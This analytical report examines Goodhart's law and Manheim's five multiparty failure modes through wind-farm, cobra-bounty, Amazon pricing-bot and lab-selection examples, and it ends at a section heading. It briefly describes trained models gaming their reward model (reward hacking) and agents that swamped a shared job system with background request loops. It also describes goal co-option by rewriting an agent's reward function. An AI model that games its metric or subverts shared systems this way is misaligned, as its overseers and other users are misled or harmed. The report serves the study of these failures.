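# Goodhart failures with several optimizers: the proposed categories and whether they are new

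## Goodhart's law with one optimizer

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimize it. A school that judges its teachers by exam results will probably get better exam results, but may not get better teaching. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy between 1968 and 1985. Most people know it in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

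Economists, policy analysts and machine-learning researchers don't always mean the same thing by "Goodhart's law". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, therefore sorted the failures by mechanism, starting from four categories that Garrabrant had listed in 2017: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first three can occur when only one party is optimizing and nobody else reacts. Manheim later proposed five more modes for several optimizers, but it is unclear whether these are new kinds of failure or the old kinds with more optimizers involved.

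The *goal* (G) is what a party wants. The *metric* (M) is the measurable stand-in that the party optimizes or uses to make decisions; many authors call it a proxy. An *optimizer* is any person, firm or program that acts to raise a metric. A *metric user* is anyone who uses a metric to make decisions (Manheim and Garrabrant write "regulator"). A *metric target* is a party whose conduct the metric scores and who can respond to being scored. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart failure as occurring when optimization makes the statistical relation between M and G collapse.

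### The case of 1975

Goodhart's own example involved many parties. The Bank of England had used direct controls to restrain bank lending more or less continuously since 1939. Around 1970 Goodhart and his colleagues estimated a demand-for-money function, an equation that relates the money people and firms hold to their incomes and to interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping the controls, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could control the money supply. The controls ended in 1971.

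Goodhart describes what followed in *Whither Now?* (1997). Banks competed for deposits and bid rates up so far that some well-placed customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, the Bank's preferred measure of monetary conditions, grew much faster than incomes and interest rates implied. The equation for broad money broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, while the one for a narrower measure continued to hold. Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

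That pattern prompted Goodhart to write, in a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone uses it as a means of control. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* identifies the paper as the source of the law. Goodhart has since called the remark a jocular footnote.

The metric user here was the Bank, the metric was broad money, and the metric targets were the banks and their customers, all of whom had interests of their own. The old controls had also prompted such responses. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, describes how customers with overdraft agreements, which they could draw on at will, borrowed early when they expected tighter limits. The prospect of control therefore raised the lending that the authorities wanted to hold down. The diagnosis of 1972–73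 is open to dispute, since critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy, and Goodhart claims only that the new competition among banks explains a large part of what happened.

### Failures that need only selection

The mechanisms are easier to see where nobody responds, as when a firm chooses sites for wind turbines. This example expands on the wind-speed illustrations in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper. G is the energy a site will yield over the years, and M is a forecast of that yield from a few weeks of readings at a measuring mast. The firm selects the sites where M is at least a threshold c, without changing anything at the sites.

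**Regressional Goodhart** follows from the simplest model, M = G + noise. A few weeks may be windier than usual, and a high forecast is partly a sign of a good site and partly a sign of lucky weeks. Selecting for a high metric also selects for the error in it. Put the average site at zero, and let G and the noise be independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance 1. For a site that scores M = 4, the expected yield is

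E[G | M = 4] = 4 × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) = 4 × 1/2 = 2.

Half the score is luck. A score of 4 can come from a site worth 4 with no luck, or from a site worth 2 with two units of luck. Under the bell curve, the likelihood of each combination falls as the sum of their squares rises. That sum is 16 in the first case and 8 in the second, the lowest possible for a score of 4, so the second combination is the most likely. A longer measuring campaign would reduce the share due to luck. With a noise variance of one third, the same score would mean an expected yield of 3.

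Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, because any inexact metric has it. It is also fairly mild. The firm will be disappointed, but the site with the highest forecast is still its best bet, and if the firm knows the two variances, it can correct every forecast in advance.

In **extremal Goodhart**, optimization moves the system to a region where the old link between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens.

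The model behind the metric may be too simple. They write this case as M = G + G′, where G′ is best read as whatever the simplification left out. Suppose the firm has only ever measured gentle sites, with mast readings r between 0 and 1, and has found that yield is about equal to r. So it uses M = r. The true relation is G = r − 0.05r², because machines stand idle more often in rough weather. At r = 1 the error is 0.05 and nobody notices it. At r = 10 the forecast is 10 and the yield is 5, which is as high as the yield ever gets. At r = 20 the forecast has doubled and the yield is zero. (The numbers are invented, but the shape is the usual one: a straight line fits well over a short stretch of a curve.)

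Alternatively, the regime may change, so that G = M + x as long as M is at or below some boundary a, and G = M + y above it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. A firm could know the relation below the boundary perfectly and still be unable to infer y from it. If the relation is a curve instead, more careful measurement within the familiar range would, at least in principle, reveal the bend.

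Machine learning offers a measured case of this kind of decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked with reward models, programs that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use such a model as the metric when they train a language model. Since human judgements are expensive, the experimenters let one large reward model play the part of the human and called its score "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimized against the small ones. One method was plain selection: generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scores highest. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For selection it followed the curve

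R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's original output. Gao and colleagues settled on this form with n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment does not capture any gap between labels and what people really want.

The fall in the gold score matters for the classification because simple regressional Goodhart cannot cause it. The formula that gave 2 for a score of 4 is a special case of one that Gao and colleagues prove, and under its assumptions a higher M always means a higher expected G. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization carried the answers outside the range on which the small model had trained. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, the small model would keep rewarding length after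 it had stopped helping. But they also allow for noise with a distribution that the formula excludes.

Formal work since then has examined that possibility, and its results depend on tails, meaning how fast the probability of extreme values falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take M = G + ξ, with an error ξ independent of G, and make the selection increasingly strict. When G has an upper limit and ξ has an exponential tail, expected G levels off and further optimization is useless, which is the *weak* form of the law. When ξ follows a power law, so that huge errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, expected G rises and then falls back towards the average of unselected cases. Over-optimizing then does harm, which is the *strong* form. A poor site needs a bigger error than a good one to clear a high threshold, and under a power law bigger errors also overshoot by more, so the top scores among the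 sites that pass tend to go to the worse ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and narrows "strong" to mean that G sinks to its minimum. It adds a *benign* form, in which M and G lose their correlation among the selected cases while G keeps rising, as in the worked example with two normal distributions. It also finds that the weight of the tail does not determine the outcome by itself, because in one dependent case an error with a lighter tail ruins the goal faster.

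### Failures that need an intervention

So far the firm has only chosen among sites. **Causal Goodhart** occurs when the firm acts on a site and its action breaks the causal link that made the metric informative. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, building enough turbines in one area alters the wind, so the relation that the firm measured beforehand no longer holds. This can happen even if the firm understood the site correctly before building.

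Their models separate three points at which an intervention can do this. One is a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Suppose open ground raises both the forecast and the yield, and the firm fells the trees at every site. Yields rise, as the firm wanted. But the sites are now all equally open, so the remaining differences between their forecasts come from influences unrelated to yield. Further selection by forecast therefore achieves little, though the outcome may still be better than if the firm had left the trees alone.

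An intervention can also act on an intermediate step between the goal and the metric. The wind that will drive the turbines also turns the cups of the measuring instrument, which produce the reading. If the firm drives the cups with a motor, the reading no longer depends on the wind. The firm can also type a higher number into the log, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. In both cases the firm can raise M as high as it likes without changing G.

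It would be odd for a firm to manipulate the readings from its own mast, but much less so for a landowner who hoped to sell the site.

### Adversarial Goodhart

The landowner is a second party, which introduces the fourth variant. In **adversarial Goodhart**, another party with a different goal causes the metric to fail. Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart are defined by what happens to the relation between M and G, whereas adversarial Goodhart is defined by who causes it. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that other agents can react in ways that create failures of any of the earlier kinds. A landowner who puts a motor on the cups commits a causal manipulation, while one who invites the firm to measure only in the stormy season makes the ordinary regressional error worse. Calling both cases adversarial is correct but leaves open how the metric failed.

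The 2018 paper divides the variant into two kinds. In the first, which the paper models as Campbell's law, the agent knows which metric the other side will use and acts on its own account. In the second, the metric user offers an incentive and the agent meets only its literal terms. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second kind a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. They hold that the many dynamics among several actors all fall into these two kinds. However, each of their models has only one agent and one metric user, and they grant that further dynamics are worth exploring.

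Gao and colleagues did not study this adversarial variant in 2022 because they judged their models not powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down once models were. Their models were GPT-3 series language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so that judgement is no guide to what later systems can do. They, too, treated the trained model itself as the adversary, manipulating the metric used to train it, so even a training run with a single developer could come to contain two parties. Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorems cover only settings without a malicious or adversarial player. They expect AI systems in practical use to face adversarial behaviour and leave the problem for later work.

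Goodhart's banking example shows that "adversarial" is too coarse a label for what several optimizers can do to a metric. In his account, the banks were competing for market share, and borrowers redeposited their loans to earn the difference in interest. None of them needed to want the Bank's equation to fail, or even to know that it existed. The Bank had also changed the system by lifting the controls, which looks like causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed. A model with one metric user and one opponent leaves out rivals whose reactions to each other cause the failure, and parties who want compatible things but still interfere with each other. Manheim's five multiparty modes were an attempt to name such cases.

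## How the five multiparty failure modes were defined

In their 2018 paper, Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *adversarial misalignment* for adversarial Goodhart without an incentive. They further divide cobra effects, which start from an incentive, into normal and non-causal ones.

### Cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant write the incentive as a change in what the agent wants:

G_A(after) = G_A(before) + M_R,

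where G_A is the agent's goal and M_R is the metric of the party that offers the reward. The agent keeps its old goal and gains a reason to raise the metric. It gains no reason to care about G_R, the goal behind the metric, so any way of raising M_R without G_R is now worth something to it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the authorities in the cobra story pay 1 unit for each dead snake. A villager needs 1.5 units to make up for the time and danger of hunting a wild cobra, but only 0.5 to make up for breeding and killing one. Without the bounty, neither is worth doing. With it, hunting still loses the villager 0.5 per snake but breeding earns 0.5, so villagers breed cobras instead of hunting them. A bounty of 2 would make hunting worthwhile, but breeding would still be more profitable.

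Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *normal* cobra effect, meaning that the agent changes the causal structure behind the metric. Nobody was breeding cobras when the authorities set the bounty, so the authorities did not account for breeding as a source of dead cobras. The villagers then made it the main source. This is the metric manipulation of causal Goodhart, except that the agent does the manipulating.

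In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the incentive has the same formula, but the agent only selects. Suppose the wind-turbine firm pays landowners in proportion to the forecast for their land, and a landowner with ten plots submits the one with the highest forecast. In the earlier model, where half of a high score is luck, the highest of ten forecasts averages about 2.2, and the plot behind it yields about 1.1. A plot picked at random would, on average, yield as much as forecast. The landowner's selection therefore makes the regressional error worse, even though it changes neither the land nor the instrument.

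### What counts as a multi-agent failure

Manheim first published his five modes in a 2018 forum post, where he asked for feedback and said he wasn't sure the list was complete. He then defined the modes and gave toy models of them in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018). He released this paper as a preprint in October 2018, and a journal published the revised version on 5 April 2019.

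Manheim treated the simplest adversarial case, in which one manipulator faces a known way of optimizing, as already covered. For instance, some electricity grids set prices and producers' output with a linear program whose criteria are known. An owner of power plants or lines can then time maintenance so that the program produces prices in the owner's favour. He gives the energy company Enron as an example. He wanted the new list to deal with more complex dynamics.

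The paper defines a multi-agent optimization failure as one in which the actions of one or more other agents lead an agent that could achieve good outcomes in some circumstances to behave in a way that harms its own outcome. Manheim says this can happen because the function the agent maximizes no longer matches its goal, or because the relationship it has learned between its actions, its metric and its goal has changed.

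A failure can meet the definition without anyone intending the harm and without the whole system breaking down. The definition covers agents of any type, except those that their designers have sealed off from the world or restricted to answering questions.

The Bank of England in the early 1970s fits this definition fairly well, at least on Goodhart's account, because it had itself lifted the controls that restrained the banks. A person who breathes smoke from two competing factories does not fit, because the harm comes entirely from what others do.

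### The argument from poker

Manheim expects such failures wherever complex agents interact, because no agent can have a complete model of the others. He illustrates this with Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player has two hidden cards and everyone shares five face-up cards.

In a game without betting, he counts 2.8 × 10¹² possible situations for two players, 3.3 × 10¹⁵ for three and 4.1 × 10¹⁸ for four. (His formula divides by 2P, where P is the number of players, but it should divide by 2ᴾ because the order of the two cards in a hand makes no difference. The figures for three and four players should be about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 2.1 × 10¹⁸, which does not affect the argument.) He cites an analysis that puts the size of a two-player version with restricted betting at around 10¹⁸, so letting two players bet enlarges the game about as much as adding two more players who cannot bet.

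The game is difficult partly because of its size and partly because bets carry information about hidden cards. Each player must re-estimate every other player's hand after each bet, but the other players know this and may bet to mislead. A player with a strong hand can bet low so that others stay in and commit more money, a tactic called slow play. To detect this, an opponent needs a model of how the first player expects others to interpret the bet. The opponent must then apply that model to every possible hand at each decision, and the work grows with the number of choices and betting stages.

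Most settings in which people and programs compete lack poker's fixed rules and fixed deck. For these settings, Manheim draws on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He infers that an agent whose model is simpler than the system will control the system imperfectly. Machine-learning systems often simplify the other agents most of all, treating their behaviour as noise or assuming that none of them is hostile. Optimization then exploits the errors in that model as it would any other errors.

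This shows that models of other agents will have gaps, but not that a given gap will hurt an agent's performance. Manheim mentions Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker although it fell far short of solving the game. Its incomplete model was good enough against those opponents. How much a gap matters therefore depends on the other players. Manheim seems to accept this in a later remark, where he expects agents with more accurate models of their opponents to manipulate simpler agents.

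### The five modes and their boundaries

In the journal version, **accidental steering** occurs when several agents alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, creating one of the single-optimizer failures. The failing agent does not, or cannot, trigger the failure alone. Each agent's influence may be harmless or even useful until the combined effect pushes the system past the range in which the metric worked.

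**Coordination failure** occurs when agents clash even though their goals are potentially compatible. For instance, they may be trying to do the same thing in conflicting ways.

In **adversarial misalignment**, the victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system. The opponent selects cases where that model performs badly, or cases that serve the opponent's own goal. A chess program does this when it learns which openings its opponent plays worst and steers the game towards them. Manheim and Garrabrant had used the same name for every adversarial case that involved no incentive, so the term is now much narrower. Manheim still uses it in the paper's abstract, but the definition in the journal version is headed "adversarial optimization".

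**Input spoofing and filtering** corrupts the evidence the victim learns from. A hotel owner can post false reviews on a rating site (spoofing) or discourage dissatisfied guests from posting real ones (filtering).

**Goal co-option** requires the opponent to control the system that the victim runs on or relies on. The opponent uses this control to change what the victim does, for example by rewriting the reward function (the formula that scores the victim's actions).

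In a later forum post, Manheim divided the five modes by whether they require an adversary. Accidental steering and coordination failure can occur even among cooperating agents, while the other three arise only when one party works against another. An engineer who builds a team of programs with a shared goal can therefore set aside those three within the team, but not accidental steering or coordination failure.

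The five modes do not include cobra effects. Manheim says incentive payments can create or magnify any of the modes, and he does not think the resulting failures are fundamentally different from the rest. That seems right, because we can know that an agent is paid to raise a metric without knowing how the metric will fail.

The category boundaries changed between the post and the paper. In the post, accidental steering was something one agent did to another, whom Manheim called the victim. In the paper, several agents produce the failure together, and any of them may suffer from it.

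The definition of goal co-option changed more. The post defined it as either changing the victim's reward function directly or manipulating variables absent from the victim's model of the system. The second half is very hard to distinguish from adversarial misalignment, which also depends on what the victim's model leaves out. In one of the post's examples, an opponent exploits quirks in the victim's goal function to make the victim pursue a new goal, as in the Campbell's law model from the paper with Garrabrant.

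In that model the agent sees which metric the other side will use and then chooses what to select for. Suppose a landowner wants to get rid of some swampy plots and knows that the wind-turbine firm buys on the basis of a few weeks' readings. He offers only the swampy plots whose readings happen to be good, so the firm's own selection leads it to buy land he wanted to sell.

An early version of the paper already places this model under adversarial misalignment, and later versions keep it there. Either category can be defended. The firm is now working for the landowner's goal, which sounds like goal co-option, but he has no access to the firm's computers or records and has only exploited a weakness in its forecasts. By moving the example, Manheim made access the test for goal co-option, whereas the post had also counted the effect on the victim's goal. The new rule is easier to apply, but the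 name fits it less well, because an opponent who intercepts and alters the victim's output commits goal co-option under the paper's definition without changing the victim's goal.

The journal's reviewers found other cases where the modes are hard to tell apart. One thought that an example of market manipulation, which the paper had classed as input spoofing, belonged under adversarial misalignment. In *Review Reports*, the published record of the peer review, Manheim called the difference "admittedly small" but distinguished the two by whether the evidence is false. Making real trades that others misread exploits their model and is adversarial misalignment, while posting a large order and immediately canceling it gives them false evidence and is input spoofing.

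The same reviewer could not see how tampering with a victim's data under goal co-option differed from spoofing its inputs. Manheim answered that a spoofer plants false data in the world and waits for the victim to collect it, while a co-opter alters the data where the victim trains on it, which may take fewer resources and be harder to notice. One reader of the forum version suggested that spoofing and co-option were both special cases of adversarial misalignment.

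These answers separate the modes, but by different criteria, namely whether the evidence is true and where the tampering happens. Other boundaries in the list depend on whether the parties' goals are compatible and whether anyone means harm. Several criteria can apply to one event, so a single case may well belong to two modes.

### How complete the list is

In the forum post, Manheim hoped that the list was exhaustive and free of overlaps, but said he was not sure of either. He said there might be failures that occur only with three or more parties, though he could not find any. In an early version of the paper, he wrote that the modes "are not exhaustive". In the journal version, he called the list "conceptually complete" but added three limits.

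Most of the examples are limited to a malicious actor and a victim, or to several individually benign agents. They leave out agents who manipulate others indirectly and those who coordinate to manipulate a system. Manheim thinks more specific classes of failure may matter when more agents are involved.

The list also omits factors that can make a metric failure worse. His example, from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, is a program that predicts more crime in areas with large minority populations. The police send more officers there and so find more crime. The new figures are fed back into the program and seem to confirm its prediction, so the metric is being checked against results that the program helped to produce.

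Finally, he excludes failures that do not directly involve over-optimizing a metric, such as a system that picks up unforeseen biases from its training data or one whose designers never made fairness a requirement. He regards these as more basic design failures.

Manheim further restricts the list by assuming that the agents optimize without explicit coordination and without prior knowledge of each other. This fits a little awkwardly with the adversarial modes, in which the opponent has to know something about the victim, though the opponent could learn it by watching. The assumption's bigger effect is to exclude parties who agree to act together.

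With these exclusions, "conceptually complete" is a modest claim, but it is hard to check. A list can be shown to be complete if it follows a rule that puts every case in some category, just as every whole number is either odd or even. Manheim offers no such rule for the five modes.

### Two tests

Manheim later described all multi-agent failures as single-agent failures with other causes, so it is reasonable to ask what the additional parties contribute in any given case. Two tests can help answer that. Both are original to this report, though each starts from something Manheim wrote.

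Under his definition, the agent fails because of what others do. The **hold-fixed test** applies this literally by supposing that the other parties keep doing what they were doing when the failing party chose its course of action, and that the failing party still acts as it did. If the failure remains, a single-optimizer description is enough, because the other parties can be treated as a fixed part of the environment.

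Manheim also attributes all five modes to models that do not account for other agents' behaviour, and says that designers can mitigate or avoid the failures if they anticipate them. In the **full-knowledge test**, the failing party receives a correct prediction of what the others will do, including how they will respond to its own choices, and nothing else changes. If the failure disappears, ignorance of the others was the cause.

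A case passes a test if the answer is yes, and it can pass one test and fail the other. Say two farms pump water from the same well. The water stays fresh as long as they pump no more than 10 units a day in total. Above that, salt water seeps in and ruins both harvests. Farm B takes 4 units, so farm A settles on 6. Then B raises its pumping to 6 without telling anyone, which brings the total to 12 and ruins both harvests.

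If B is held at 4 units, A's 6 units do no harm, so the case fails the hold-fixed test. If A is told that B will pump 6, A will cut back to 4 and save its crop, so the case passes the full-knowledge test.

The result is different if the well has no salt and each farm can pump either 4 or 6 units. Suppose a farm's harvest equals the water it pumps, minus 1.5 for every farm that pumps 6. If both pump 4, each harvests 4. If only A pumps 6, A harvests 4.5 and B harvests 2.5. If both pump 6, each harvests 3. When B is held at 4, A gains by pumping more, and nothing has gone wrong for A. But if A knows that B will pump 6, A still does better by pumping 6, because it harvests 3 instead of 2.5. Both farms end up with 3 when each could have had 4, even though they can foresee this.

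The last two variants also include the salt. In one, A's meter is faulty, so A pumps 8 units while believing it pumps 6. In the other, B has been pumping 6 units all along, but A assumed 4.

| What goes wrong | Does the failure remain with B held fixed? | Does it vanish if A predicts B correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| B raises its pumping unannounced | No | Yes |
| Each farm gains by pumping more, whatever the other does | No | No |
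| A's own meter is faulty | Yes | No |
| A misjudged B from the start | Yes | Yes |

The second row is a problem for the claim that all these failures come from incomplete models. Manheim gives overfishing as an example of accidental steering. Fishing fleets in several regions each see only their local fish, and together they push the whole population past the point of collapse. A reader of the forum post objected that people can overfish while knowing exactly what will happen. The objection holds for fleets in the same position as the farms in the second row, but not for fleets that would stop if they could see the total.

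Drawing on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, Manheim notes that people can limit the overuse of a shared resource only if they notice or anticipate the conflict and can also devise a reliable mechanism, so knowledge alone is not enough. The full-knowledge test supposes that only the failing party receives the prediction, but Manheim addresses his advice to designers and policymakers, who might change the rules of a market or a fishery. Someone with more power than the party that suffers might therefore be able to prevent a case that fails this test.

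Neither test can be applied mechanically. The full-knowledge test assumes a complete prediction that, according to the poker argument, nobody could have, so it can help diagnose a failure but not show how to prevent one. The result of the hold-fixed test depends on when the other parties are held fixed. For example, the first and last rows of the table describe the same pumping on the day of the disaster and differ only in whether B was already taking 6 units when A made its plan.

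## Accidental steering: two pricing programs and a 23.7 million dollar book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones. The new copies were priced at $1,730,045.91 and, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, $2,198,177.95. Manheim cites the case under accidental steering, the first of his five modes.

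Eisen (2011) kept reloading the book's page and reported the prices in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The pattern held for the next week, and Eisen concluded that both sellers were using pricing programs.

One full round multiplies both prices by

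0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

so they doubled about every three days. Ten rounds multiply them by about 10.78, which carries bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 to $23,698,697. The peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April was $23,698,655.93. The $41 difference is what one would expect from rounding in the two multipliers. Nobody knows where the climb began, but from a price of about $135 it would have taken some 41 rounds to reach $2.2 million, so the programs had probably been at it for weeks before anyone in the laboratory looked.

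### Two sensible rules

Eisen found profnath's rule easy to explain. A seller who has a copy and wants to be slightly cheaper than everyone else will ask $9.98 when the rival asks $10.00. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since a seller who always charges more than the competition should sell nothing. Eisen's preferred guess, which would make the rule reasonable, is that bordeebook did not have the book. Some buyers might pay extra to deal with bordeebook because it had a great deal of positive feedback, and it could then buy profnath's copy and send that on. Its price, 27 per cent above profnath's, would cover the purchase and leave a profit.

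Write u for the undercutting multiplier, k for the markup and b for bordeebook's price. After n rounds,

bₙ = (u × k)ⁿ × b₀.

The price grows without limit if the product u × k is above 1, stays the same if it is exactly 1, and sinks towards zero if it is below 1. With u at 0.9983, the largest markup that avoids a runaway is about 0.17 per cent, so almost any worthwhile markup would have caused one. If two sellers both undercut by 0.17 per cent, the price would fall instead, though more slowly, halving about every 204 rounds. Inspecting either program alone would not have revealed which way the price would go.

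On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97, the same markup as before. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. The old multipliers would have raised bordeebook's price from $134.97 to about $171, $217 and then $275, skipping $237.19, so somebody had probably changed a rule or intervened manually.

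Eisen remarks that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. Such checks are simple to build. In the experiment *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), the dashboard people use to design pricing programs shows a minimum and a maximum possible price. A maximum would have stopped the climb but would not have brought back a sensible price. Bordeebook's price would have settled at the maximum, with profnath's 0.17 per cent below it.

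### Manheim's two models

Manheim gives two toy models of accidental steering. In the one he calls group overoptimization, the metric and the goal agree up to a boundary a, beyond which the metric reverses direction. No single agent can push the metric past a, but the agents' combined effect can. If a = 10, a metric of 10 corresponds to a goal of 10, but a metric of 11 corresponds to a goal of −1. Apart from the need for more than one agent, this is the regime change of extremal Goodhart.

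The other model, catastrophic threshold failure, gives each agent i a variable xᵢ that only it can see. Its metric is xᵢ, and its goal depends on everyone's total:

Gᵢ = a + Σx while Σx ≤ T,

Gᵢ = a − Σx once Σx > T.

The constant a can be set to zero. Let the threshold T be 10 and let every agent choose 4. With two agents, the total is 8 and so is the goal. A third agent choosing 4 brings the total to 12, and the goal falls to −12, but each agent's own metric is still 4. If each of the three had chosen 3⅓, the goal would have reached its maximum of 10. The agents want the same thing and fail only because none of them can see the total.

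*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that comes fairly close to this model. Software agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A few such programs might have done no harm, but together they swamped the system. Unlike the agents in Manheim's model, which share one goal, these were each trying to get their own jobs through, so an agent that knew about the flood of requests might well have responded by sending its own more often.

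The book fits the threshold model less well, although Manheim discusses it directly below the formula. He says it shows that "runaway dynamics are possible even in the simplest cases", which is true, but the threshold model has no dynamics. It adds up contributions once, and any total below the limit is safe. The two sellers' prices fed into each other day after day. Prices would run away if the product of the sellers' two multipliers was above 1, and it was, so no starting price was safe.

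The price also had a limit, the most that anyone would pay for the book, and any harm came from exceeding it. Profnath presumably wanted to sell a book at a good price, and its proxy for that was being the cheapest seller of a new copy. Bordeebook, on Eisen's guess, wanted to profit on resale, and its proxy was its margin over profnath's price. Both conditions held all the way up to $23.7 million, but they no longer made a sale likely, since being the cheapest attracts buyers only at prices that somebody would consider paying.

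That is an extremal failure that the two sellers caused together, so the case meets Manheim's definition of accidental steering. It is still a weak example of Goodhart's law, because each program only restored a ratio and wasn't trying to maximize any number. Eisen's account also doesn't show that either seller lost a sale, since used copies were available at $35.54.

The case may also count as a coordination failure. If bordeebook meant to buy profnath's copy and resell it, a sale would have benefited both sellers, yet they still hindered each other. Manheim does not strictly separate the two modes. He calls overfishing, his example of accidental steering, a "type of coordination failure".

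### Laboratories selected for output

Manheim's other example is a simulation in *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016). The simulated laboratories do not find new ways to degrade statistical rigour, although Manheim describes the example as one in which academics do.

There are 100 of them, and each has a level of effort e between 1 and 100. Effort makes results more reliable but takes time. At each step a laboratory starts a study with probability

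h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e.

It also has a power W, the chance that it will get a positive result when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the chance of a positive result is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e).

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With W at 0.8, the formulas give these results for a careful laboratory and a careless one that test only new hypotheses.

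| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started per step | 0.625 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Papers per step | 0.078 | 0.68 |
| Share of papers that are wrong | 36% | 88% |
| True findings per step | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much. After each step, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one that has accumulated the most rewards from publishing founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory copies its parent's level of effort, with a small random change about one time in a hundred.

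Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory at effort 75 and ran the simulation 50 times, for a million steps each. Effort fell and the share of false findings rose. When they held effort constant and let power vary instead, the laboratories ended up with a positive result for every hypothesis they tested. With replication added, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications and the original laboratory's penalty for a failed one was 100 times the reward for a paper.

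The result has held up well in later simulations. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and got the same decline. They also found a coding error in the runs where the rate at which laboratories replicate earlier work could evolve. With the error fixed, replications rise to nearly all of the work before falling again, because sloppy replications are well rewarded for a while. The false-positive rate still ends at 0.67, and a published correction to the original paper leaves its conclusions unchanged. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs*, had already reproduced the decline before testing random audits as a remedy. In a related model, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, weakened the selection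 and found the results only marginally less dramatic.

This may not be steering, though. In the runs without replication, what a laboratory publishes depends only on its own effort and luck. No laboratory changes its methods during its lifetime, responds to a rival, or tries to publish more. All the optimizing happens in the rule that decides which laboratories multiply, based on one metric, success in publishing. This resembles the wind-turbine firm picking sites by forecast, except that the winners have slightly altered offspring and the selection repeats for a million rounds. Smaldino and McElreath also place the selection pressure at the level of institutions.

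The failure largely remains under the hold-fixed test. The laboratories already keep the same habits for life, yet quality still declines. The decline depends on imperfect copying, since every laboratory starts out identical, but it doesn't require the laboratories to react. A single-optimizer description therefore seems to be enough.

The result of the full-knowledge test depends on whose failure is being tested. A university that counts papers but wants sound ones could hire differently if it could correctly predict each laboratory's errors, but a careful laboratory would gain nothing from knowing that careless ones will produce more successors. Smaldino and McElreath's evidence from real science suggests that researchers' knowledge of the problem has not been enough to fix it. A much-cited paper warned psychologists in 1962 that their studies had too little statistical power. In 44 reviews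 of work published between 1960 and 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no sign of improvement.

Whether counting papers works also depends on the goal. In the last row of the table, the careless laboratory makes more true discoveries per step than the careful one, because it runs more studies and, in the model, keeps its power. Counting papers would therefore have worked quite well if the goal were simply the number of true findings, but it fails if the goal is for readers to be able to believe what is published.

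Real researchers do watch and imitate one another, and Smaldino and McElreath expect this would speed the decline. Manheim also mentions a more general model by Braganza, in which agents share a social goal but compete on a metric, and they develop strategies that together defeat the goal. Braganza's model is much closer to steering than the simulation is.

### Holding the rival's price fixed

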